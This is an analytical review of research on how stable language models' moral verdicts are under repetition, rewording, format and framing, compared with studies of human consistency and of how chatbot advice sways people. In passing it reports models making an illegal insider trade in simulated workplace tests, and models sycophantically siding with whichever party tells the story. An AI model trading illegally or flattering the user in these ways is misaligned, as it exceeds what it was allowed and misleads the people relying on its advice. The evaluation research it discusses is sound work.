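| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Based on the noise floors, two runs of the same post therefore gave different labels roughly 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the model. Many changes were minor. Of 78 changed verdicts in the posts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 15 times, only 35 reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was at fault. Someone who sent one of these posts twice to one of these models would usually have got the same verdict, at least at this fairly low temperature.

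### Rewriting the story

Surface edits affect some models more than van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude. They consider the effect small because the edits flip 7.5% of verdicts on average, which is within the range of the noise floors, but the noise floor overstates how many flips chance would cause. By chance alone, a new run would differ from the majority verdict of three runs roughly a third to two-thirds as often as those three runs would disagree with each other. For GPT-4.1, chance would therefore flip about 1% to 3% of verdicts, well below its actual flip rate of 7.3%. DeepSeek's flip rate of 8.2%, however, could be almost entirely due to chance.

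Some of the surface edits may also have mattered morally. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image. Still, surface edits changed no verdicts in 59% of the posts.

Persuasion cues are harder to interpret because they add information. If a narrator admits that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a sensible adviser might well become less sympathetic. Telling the model that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. That share also rose by 1.9 points when narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong.

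The post about the girlfriend and her cup of Earl Grey is an extreme example. It originally ended with the narrator asking whether he was in the wrong. When Gemini replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". His actions were the same in both versions. A defensive tone might reflect how he had spoken to her, but it seems like weak evidence for such a large change. Verdicts on this post flipped 26 times, and 24 of those flips went from not blaming the narrator to blaming him.

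Of the three kinds of rewriting, changing the narration flipped verdicts most often, at a rate of 24.3%. The third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3%. Both narration rewrites moved verdicts away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as evidence that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally important.

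Changes to the wording and labels seem at least as likely an explanation. The original posts were already in the first person, and the other rewritten version kept them that way. That version mainly removed references to Reddit and changed the closing question to something like "Am I at fault?", yet it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The researchers also adapted their instructions to each version and changed the labels. On the forum, "NTA" means that the other party is to blame, but one of the replacement labels means only that the poster is not in the wrong. A model that judged no one to be at fault could reasonably choose that label, which would count as a flip even though its judgment was the same. The perspective itself may therefore account for only a small part of the 24.3%.

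Across all eleven rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed. In 58% of those changes, or about 7% of all verdicts, the model reversed its judgment of whether the narrator was at fault. These reversals made up only 28% of GPT-4.1's changed verdicts, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

The tone of the explanations gave little sign of these changes. The models used slightly more confident language in the third-person versions, but the difference was less than one word in a thousand.

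### Changing how the model answers

Two small formatting changes that added no information about the conflict each flipped about 23% of verdicts on unaltered posts. One was asking for the explanation before the verdict. The other was moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate block of text where developers put standing instructions.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they tested, but the comparison isn't fair. For this part of the study, they chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's original verdicts. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a much larger share of difficult posts, whose verdicts would flip more often whatever the researchers changed. It also has only 100 unaltered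 posts, so the figures for individual models could easily be off by several points.

Switching to free text changes verdicts much more, and this change is probably more important because people normally talk to chatbots in free text. When the models received the post without instructions or labels, 55% of verdicts differed from the original. The share blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many answers offered sympathy and practical suggestions instead.

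The model that sorted the free-text answers into categories could account for part of this fall, since it chose "No Verdict" much more often than human readers did, but it can't account for all of it. It gave that label to 21% of the free-text answers, and even if all of those had blamed the narrator, the share that did so would be about 30%, still below 38.2%. The sorting was more reliable on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault, and those verdicts shifted the same way. In free text, 775 changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 100 changed the other way. A person who describes a quarrel in a chat app is therefore much less likely to be told they were wrong than the models' scores on labelled tests would suggest.

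Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also changed their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them on the smaller sample and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The other models had slightly higher flip rates when the format changed, but the two groups contain different models, so it is hard to say how much the reasoning helped.

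Researchers could read the reasoning of three of the four models. In 46% of these reasoning texts, the model went back to check its conclusion or consider another view. This was more common on posts where verdicts were unstable. When a model rechecked under all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. Difficult posts probably produce both the rechecking and the instability, rather than the rechecking causing the instability. QwQ-32B rechecked the most and was the least stable, often writing "but wait" and turning to the alternative without settling on a view.

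### Close calls

Verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time when they blamed only the other party, 29.8% when they blamed only the narrator, 50.6% when they blamed everyone and 54.0% when they blamed no one. These figures need some caution because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva elsewhere give 30.2% for "no one at fault", and the category rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, well above the 12.4% they report. The order is still believable, since a verdict that no one is at fault can change if the model becomes slightly more critical of either person.

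The researchers also tested whether the posts with the most varied verdicts on repeated runs were the ones that flipped after rewriting. They calculated each post's normalized entropy from 14 runs and used a separate run as the reference verdict. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The paper's summary gives higher figures, from 0.37 to 0.71, which seem to come from a calculation that did not keep the runs separate.)

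An edit should reverse the model's usual verdict more easily when its verdicts were already divided. Suppose an edit cuts the odds of a "not at fault" verdict to a third of what they were. If the model gave that verdict 95% of the time before, it will now give it 86% of the time, and most users won't notice a difference. If it gave the verdict 60% of the time, the rate will drop to 33%, and the opposite verdict will become more common.

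But part of the correlation would exist even if the edits did nothing. On a post with a normalized entropy of 0.4, two runs of the unchanged text would disagree roughly 35% to 45% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's model predicts a flip rate of 35% to 55% for such posts, so chance could explain most of those flips. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, but the predicted flip rate is 15% to 25%, so the edits must cause most of the flips on those posts.

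This means that the verdicts on apparently settled posts were less stable than repeated runs suggested. Edits may still affect close calls, but the flip rate can't measure that effect. If the reference verdict was equally likely to go either way, the new verdict will differ from it half the time, whatever the edit does.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that verdicts change mostly in morally ambiguous cases, which thoughtful people also disagree about. This argument is partly circular, because they measure ambiguity by how much the model's own verdicts vary. The models' written reasoning provides somewhat more independent evidence. When one model rechecked its conclusion on a post, the others did so on the same post 85% of the time, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the post rather than from one model's quirks.

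Even if a case is ambiguous, the verdict a user gets can still be arbitrary. Ambiguity explains why there are good arguments on both sides, but not why one person hears that she was wrong and another, who sent exactly the same words, hears that she wasn't. A model could avoid this by saying every time that the case was close.

### Newer models

The four main models in this study were all released before July 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the study on current models. The closest substitute is Libert and colleagues' main experiment, which included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tested decisions in simulated jobs, so it provides little evidence about everyday conflicts.

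The same model could be very steady in one situation and unsteady in another. When a customer asked a financial service about its data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details in almost every run. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, usually only linked to the policy, the preferred response under its instructions, but it departed from this in 10% to 15% of runs. Two of its runs with randomly chosen wordings would therefore disagree about 18% to 26% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score for coherent behaviour was 0.99 out of 1 in a scenario about a chemical leak but only 0.21 in the data policy scenario. Newer models still vary from run to run, and a good result on one dilemma is a poor predictor of the result on another.

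### How steady people are

People change their verdicts too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people twice, six to eight days apart, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

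On average, 49% of the ratings changed in a week, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas and was 10% for the bridge dilemma. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, which was labelled "neither". If "neither" counts as a verdict, about a quarter of the verdicts changed. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six answers.

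The reversals are concerning because most don't seem to have resulted from further thought. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time, those who had changed a rating once were also more likely to change it again.

An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), reached a more favourable conclusion. It measured how far 122 adults endorsed utilitarian choices in two sessions at least eight days apart. Their average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66, which the researchers called strong consistency. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same correlation in their own data, alongside the 14% of reversals. A correlation can be high even when many individual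 verdicts change, because it mainly measures whether the people who were most utilitarian the first time were still the most utilitarian the second time.

People, like the models, are least consistent on difficult cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, of 82 people, participants gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice, and 86% to 88% of the time when the choice was controversial. Allowing for variation among participants, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time. This is better evidence about ambiguity than the entropy result, because the researchers measured controversy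 by disagreement between different people.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people. Their answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, again more often on harder choices. People who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. Similarly, more rechecking went with less stable verdicts in the reasoning models.

The models' 3% to 9% disagreement between runs of the same Reddit post looks good next to these figures, but the studies differ too much to compare directly. The Reddit posts include many easy cases, while researchers designed most of the human dilemmas to be hard. People also answered days apart, so their mood or attention could have changed, and they saw slightly altered versions of each question. But some may have remembered and repeated their first answer, which a model in a new conversation can't do. A fair test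 would give people and current models the same everyday conflicts, with the same labels and small changes.

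## How the wording and setting of a question change the verdict

Asking a model the same question twice can miss its largest inconsistencies. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* repeated thousands of prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two weeks and got the same answer 98.8% of the time. But the model usually answered "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the same action.

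### Yes-or-no questions

The study used 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying, redistributing money and sacrificing a few people to save many. It tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several reasoning settings, in 1.35 million single-question conversations. One pair of prompts differed only in whether they asked "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the proposed action. Both told the same story and ended with "Answer ONLY with yes or no."

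A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one of these questions and "no" to the other, so half of its answers should be "no". When the instructions listed "yes" first, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 87%, both with reasoning switched off. Sonnet's figure is based on fewer than half of the planned comparisons, because some of its replies contained no clear "yes" or "no", but the imbalance is too large for the missing comparisons to matter much.

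A model could produce this pattern because it favours the word "no", because it favours whichever option comes last, or because it tends to disagree. To tell these apart, the study first reversed the order of the options. Let d₁ be the rate of "yes" to the approve question minus the rate of "no" to the oppose question when "yes" comes first, and d₂ the same difference when "no" comes first. Both are zero for a consistent model. Then:

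position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Listing "no" first cut Sonnet 4.5's share of "no" answers from 95% to about 75%. Its d₁ was −0.91 and its d₂ was about −0.49, which gives a position effect of −0.21 and a word effect of −0.70.

To test whether the model favoured the word "no" or the disagreement it expresses, the study replaced the words with letters, such as A for yes and B for no, and swapped their meanings and order. Sonnet 4.5 then chose the letter that meant "yes" about 52% of the time, so it had favoured the word itself. With letters, though, it developed a new preference for B, which it chose about 70% of the time.

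GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a different problem. With reasoning off, it answered "no" to about 54% of the ordinary questions, so a simple test would have shown almost nothing wrong. But when the answers were labeled with letters, it chose the letter that meant "yes" about 71% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The study calls this *verdict attachment*, and it also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2.

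This result depends on how the opposite question is built. The researchers also rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that each version asked about a different course of action. For Maya, these might be "Should Maya keep her promise?" and "Should Maya go to the concert?" Luna's preference for the "yes" letter then fell to about 56%, which could be chance, but when it answered in ordinary words, it now said "no" about 67% of the time. The two Claude models did so 97% to 98% of the time. These rewritten questions are closer to how people talk. Someone who asked Sonnet 4.5 for a yes or no on each of two options would nearly always have heard "no" to both.

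After a correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting still showed some bias of this kind. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones.

The bias was largest when a model was close to undecided. The study describes this with a logistic curve:

P(endorse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is how favourably the model rates the action compared with the alternative, from −1 to 1, based on numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The effect of the question's form is m, whose sign depends on which form the researcher uses, and s controls how gradually the verdict changes as θ changes. If m and s are both 0.3, a model that rates the two options equally (θ = 0) endorses the action 73% of the time with one form and 27% with the other. If it rates the action much more favourably (θ = 0.9), the rates are 98% and 88%. Almost any model will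 therefore look consistent on a test made up of easy dilemmas.

The curve predicts averages better than individual cases. Fitted to Haiku 4.5's answers on the original dilemmas, it predicted an average word effect of −0.44 on ten new ones, close to the observed −0.49. However, its predictions for each dilemma had a correlation of only 0.20 with the results.

Repeating identical prompts revealed little of the effect of wording and setting. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. Luna's verdicts varied both when the prompt was repeated and when its wording or setting changed, while the Claude models' verdicts were repeatable but heavily biased.

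This bias is less worrying for ordinary advice because most people don't ask a chatbot for one-word answers. In the study, models told to decide on a single course of action and state it in their own words made a clear choice in 97.5% of answers. Those choices agreed fairly well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). The one-word format matters more when software acts on the answer, or when researchers use yes-or-no questions to identify a model's values.

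### Inaction and the status quo

Nineteen of those dilemmas came from materials that Cheung, Maier and Lieder used in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They found that models often gave the same answer to opposite questions, far more than people did. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models leaned towards "no". The models were also more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this tendency to favour inaction *omission bias*.

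A bias towards answering "no" is easy to confuse with a bias towards inaction. If someone asks "Should I report my colleague?", either bias would lead a model to advise against it. Researchers can separate the two by also asking "Should I keep quiet?", where "no" means reporting the colleague. Most users ask only one of these questions, so their choice of wording may decide the advice they get.

A third tendency is *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for it with policy dilemmas. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether wind farms should have to pause their turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the paired prompt says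 the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 base scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They ran each one with costs from 1% to 100%, once as a new policy and once as an existing one. Six chatbots produced 28,800 answers, which another model sorted into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear". The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

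ScholarPeer also reports that the odds were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5. The larger number probably comes from a statistical model that compares similar cases, for example within the same scenario, which usually increases an odds ratio.

Existing and new policies differ in more than wording, since people may have made plans around an existing policy and repealing it takes effort. But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the effect. If a chatbot supported every policy whose cost was below some limit, the averages would imply a limit of 34% for new policies and 70% for existing ones, because the costs were spread evenly from 1% to 100%. Few people would think that a policy is worth twice the sacrifice once it is in force.

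Another weakness of the wind turbine example is that a chatbot that tends to say "no" will favor the status quo whether it is asked "Should we introduce the policy?" or "Should we repeal it?" This bias, seen in the previous experiments, could therefore explain at least part of the 36-point gap. Asking "Should we keep the policy?" would separate the two explanations, because a "no" would then count against the status quo.

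The researchers found no clear status quo bias in advice about recipes or home heating, so the bias may be limited to certain kinds of question.

### Paraphrases

The changes described so far altered the question itself or the starting situation, whereas a paraphrase should alter neither. Oh and Demberg reported in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that surface changes to a dilemma could make models' answers unstable, but two studies from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how serious the problem is.

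*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, from May, tested five leading models on ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas, with and without reasoning, and took the majority verdict from three runs of each version. Both versions of a dilemma received the same verdict in 94 of 100 comparisons, contrary to the study's prediction that paraphrases would often change verdicts. Qwen3.5's verdicts matched on all ten pairs in both modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each matched on ten without reasoning and nine with it, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each matched on nine in both modes.

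In September, Libert and colleagues reported swings of up to 99 percentage points. Their nine models had jobs to do in three simulated workplaces:

- **Chemical spill.** The model monitors an industrial site and detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the spill, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The harm ranges from a contained breach to poison reaching a wildlife reserve and a school.
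- **Smart-home upgrade.** The model works in technical support and has instructions to recommend upgrades that suit the customer. A confused elderly customer has already declined one because of her budget. The price ranges from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension.
- **Financial data.** A prospective customer asks what a financial service does with personal data. The model may answer directly, but its instructions prefer a link to the privacy policy. The data ranges from a name and email address to medical records.

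The five paraphrases of each scenario kept every number and every morally relevant fact. For example, a sentence saying that the customer had turned down the upgrade because of her budget might become one saying that she had refused it because money was tight.

The first four numeric columns below give overall scores for coherent behaviour, from 0 to 1, which combine stability, monotonicity, decisiveness and Pareto viability. The last column gives the largest difference that paraphrasing made to a model's rate of taking the action, at any of the five severity levels in any scenario.

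| Model | Chemical spill | Financial data | Smart-home upgrade | Average | Largest swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
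| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

Some changes in verdict were sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2% when it cost half the customer's pension. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose, but then more often again at the highest price, which is hard to justify.

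A steady verdict could also be a bad sign. In the financial scenario, Claude kept giving the customer details even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online.

### How both results can be true

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without reasoning, it gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs in one study, and it had the largest swing of any model in the other. Differences between the models therefore can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

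Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because a model can easily have both a large maximum swing and a good average. The 99-point swing is the largest across 15 combinations of scenario and severity, and it compares the two most different of five paraphrases. Suppose a model reversed its verdict for one paraphrase in one combination and was otherwise perfectly steady. Its maximum swing would be nearly 100 points. But two random paraphrases from a randomly chosen combination would get different verdicts less than 3% of the time, and the model would have about a 76% chance of passing a test of ten such pairs. Claude was probably less steady than this imaginary model.

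The ten pairs were also mostly clear cases. Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 18 of the 20 prompts. The other two concerned a friend's fraud and an organ transplant. Without reasoning, paraphrasing changed a model's verdict only twice, both times in those pairs. Libert and colleagues chose situations in which either action was defensible, and the logistic curve predicts that wording should matter more in such cases.

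Majority verdicts also hide smaller changes. If a paraphrase lowers a model's "permissible" rate from 95% to 60%, the majority verdict usually stays the same, but Libert and colleagues would record a swing of 35 percentage points.

Finally, the tasks differed. The May study used short prompts asking whether an act was permissible. Libert and colleagues placed the model in the middle of a job, with instructions, messages and tools, and it had to act or wait. This kind of prompt contains many more incidental details that a paraphrase can change.

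Another experiment with the insider trading scenario suggests that these details matter. Libert and colleagues changed one kind of detail at a time and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 0% of runs with some company names and 88.7% with others. Across the four models that ever made the trade, they measured each effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Changing the name of the AI, its manager, its tools or the stock had fairly small effects of 0.11 to 0.16. Changing the company's name or the formatting had effects of 0.20 to 0.25, and rewording the text had an effect above 0.53. The effects tended to be larger when more of the text changed.

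The other three models refused to trade in all 27,000 runs of the altered scenarios, as they had at every temperature.

Neither study gives a good estimate for everyday advice. Ten mostly clear cases are too few, and a chatbot advising someone about a quarrel does not have to enter a code or complete a sale. Together, though, the results suggest that a model can be reliable on most moral questions but almost completely dependent on phrasing for a few, and a user has no way to know which kind they have asked.

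### Stated ethical frameworks

Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models give steadier answers when the prompt fixes the moral theory in advance. They used utilitarianism, deontology (which judges actions by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which looks at a person's character), and wrote three prompts per theory for each scenario. The scenarios involved conflicts between truth and consequences, fairness and efficiency, or emotion and detached reasoning.

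The rate of contradictions between a model's answers ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school of thought. These results are weak evidence about leading chatbots because the models tested (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) are small enough for researchers to run on their own computers.

Nokhiz and colleagues also varied more than the style of the prompts. They kept the background story the same but changed the moral tension that each question emphasised. If one question stresses the duty to be honest and the next stresses the harm that honesty would cause, a deontologist might reasonably give different answers, since most versions of deontology include more than one duty. The 78% therefore combines sensitivity to wording with responses to different questions. A fairer test of wording would keep the emphasis fixed and change only the style.

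The moral framework a model gives for its verdict can also change between runs. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* had models choose the framework behind each verdict from six options, including "other". Over three runs of the same prompt, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, while the stated framework varied on 4 to 22. Two people could therefore get the same advice justified by different principles, which matters if they apply those principles to their next problem.

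### Who is asking

A chatbot usually hears about a conflict from one of the people in it. Cheng and colleagues tested models with each party's account and found that in nearly half of conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was telling the story.

When a model clears both sides of a conflict, the cause is probably sycophancy in many cases, but general leniency could produce a similar number. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts. Clearing both could also be correct, if neither did anything wrong. The inconsistency is most obvious when the model tells each party that the other is to blame.

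The identity of the people in a story can also change the verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* included ten dilemmas, each in three versions that varied characteristics such as nationality, religion, age or social class. Without reasoning, models gave verdicts that differed between versions in one to three of the ten dilemmas.

Some of these differences were justified. In one dilemma, a parent steals food from a supermarket. DeepSeek-V3.1 excused an unemployed parent whose children hadn't eaten for two days and a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. The study presents this as a typical example of demographic inconsistency, but the professional had no comparable need, and a model that ignored this would give worse advice. A better test would have kept the children's hunger the same and changed only the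 parent's background.

### What explicit reasoning changes

Users can often choose whether a model reasons at length before it answers. The May study compared each of its five models with this feature on and off. Here is how many of the ten paraphrase pairs and ten demographic dilemmas produced inconsistent verdicts, along with the share of all scenarios on which the majority verdict or stated framework changed when reasoning was on:

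| Model | Paraphrase pairs, off → on | Demographic dilemmas, off → on | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning did not make verdicts more consistent across paraphrases. Two models did worse by one pair each, which could easily be chance. Demographic inconsistency fell from nine cases in 50 to five, so the study recommends switching reasoning on when fairness matters. That drop is weak support for the recommendation, particularly since some of the inconsistencies may have been appropriate.

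Some verdicts would have changed even without reasoning. If three runs of a prompt disagree on 7% of scenarios, two majority verdicts will differ by chance on up to about 5%. The rates for DeepSeek and Qwen are higher, so reasoning probably changed some of their verdicts. The changes in stated framework are weaker evidence of an effect, because those labels varied so much between runs of the same prompt.

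The models also differed in how much they reasoned. Qwen3.5 used an average of 2,639 tokens per answer and Claude only 33, barely two sentences. Claude's verdicts may have stayed the same because it reasoned so little.

The study also reports that reasoning increased agreement on the 21 scenarios that had divided the models, from an average of 5.4 agreeing pairs of models out of ten to 6.7. But it selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning, so some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared on a second attempt, with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, the models also disagreed on four scenarios where they had all agreed before, and agreement over the full set hardly changed.

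Reasoning had a clearer effect on yes-or-no questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, turning reasoning on reduced Sonnet 4.5's share of "no" answers from about 95% to about 60% when "yes" came first. Luna's preference for the letter that meant "yes" fell from 71% to 61% at its high reasoning setting. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even maximum reasoning removed only the effect of option order, and the preference for the word "no" remained. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in more than 96% of their answers, so a user who had turned reasoning on would usually have received the same kind of quick answer as before.

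## How reading one of two opposite answers changes people's judgments

This variation would matter much less if people ignored chatbots' moral advice. A week after collecting ChatGPT's contradictory answers, Krügel and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether such answers influence people, and found that participants tended to agree with whichever answer they had read. Later experiments with newer models and more ordinary dilemmas mostly found the same effect, but its size varies a lot and its cause is unclear.

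### The first experiment

The researchers asked ChatGPT questions such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five ..." According to *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early version of the paper, the first answer argued for the sacrifice. Later answers were mixed, and from these the researchers ended up with three for the sacrifice and three against. They don't report how often ChatGPT contradicted itself, and the wording of the question also varied, so the study can only show how opposite advice affects the people who receive it.

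The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents through an online panel and paid them $1.25 each for about five minutes. Each person read either the switch dilemma or the bridge dilemma, saw a screenshot of one of the six answers, and said whether the sacrifice was the right thing to do. Some screenshots named ChatGPT, and the researchers explained that it was an AI chatbot trained to talk the way people do. In the others, they removed every mention of ChatGPT and credited the same text to an unnamed "moral advisor". The study had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two advisers, two sides and three answers per side.

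The same team's follow-up paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gives the percentages for the bridge dilemma:

| Adviser | Approved of pushing after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| "Moral advisor" | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

The advice determined which side had the majority with either adviser. The advice also had a clear effect in the switch dilemma (p < 0.001 for both advisers).

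A gap of 38 points means that at least 38% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger after reading one answer and disapproved after reading the other. If a chatbot gives one of the two answers at random, whether these people approve is also a matter of chance.

Krügel and colleagues say that the effect was almost the same whether or not people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. This claim fits the results for the switch dilemma (p = 0.622) but is too strong for the bridge dilemma, where the effect was 17 points larger for the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). With groups of about 100 people, the true difference could plausibly be between zero and about 35 points. People may well have discounted ChatGPT's advice somewhat, but they were far from ignoring it.

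### The people left out

These percentages leave out most of the participants. Near the end of the survey, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and which side it had taken. The researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who got both right. They had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result. But people answered these questions after giving their own judgment. Someone who had only skimmed the screenshot might have guessed that the advice agreed with them, and they would have stayed in the analysis only if it did.

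This could create a gap in approval rates even if the advice had no effect. Suppose half of all people approve of the sacrifice whatever they read, and that people correctly recall advice 60% of the time when they agree with it and 30% of the time when they don't. Of every 100 people who saw advice for the sacrifice, 30 who approved and 15 who disapproved would recall it correctly and remain in the analysis, so the approval rate would be 67%. The rate would be 33% among those who saw advice against it.

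No one has shown that this happened, and later experiments that excluded almost no participants also found that advice changes judgments, so the effect is probably real. But it may be much smaller than 38 points. For example, if the people who failed the questions had ignored the advice, the gap among all 1,851 participants would have been about 16 points. Results for the full sample would show how large the gap was.

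The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so it can't show whether one answer raised approval, the other lowered it, or both.

### The bridge dilemma in Japan

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a comparison with no advice. In February 2024, 1,814 people in Japan each received a recommendation on one of four tasks, credited to either ChatGPT or an expert. The tasks were the switch dilemma, the bridge dilemma, a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, and a choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30.

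Ikeda produced the inconsistent advice that the paper's title refers to by asking GPT-4 to argue for each option, so the inconsistency differs from that of ChatGPT's answers in 2022. Eight students rated how persuasive the arguments were, and Ikeda picked ones with similar ratings. This makes the two sides easier to compare, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have given both answers to someone who simply asked for advice.

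In the switch dilemma, people's judgments moved towards the advice, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. In the bridge dilemma, judgments did not differ significantly between the five groups (one for each combination of adviser and side, and one with no advice; p = 0.306).

The no-advice group came from a separate survey of 111 people three weeks earlier, in which 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 22.5% in the bridge dilemma. The comparison is not ideal, because these people judged both dilemmas, one after the other, while participants in the main study had only one task. But this difference can't explain the bridge result, because the groups that received opposite advice were all in the main study. The reported test statistic implies that approval in the two ChatGPT groups differed by no more than about 15 points. Ikeda's study could easily have missed a modest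 effect of the advice, but not one as large as the 38 points in the American study.

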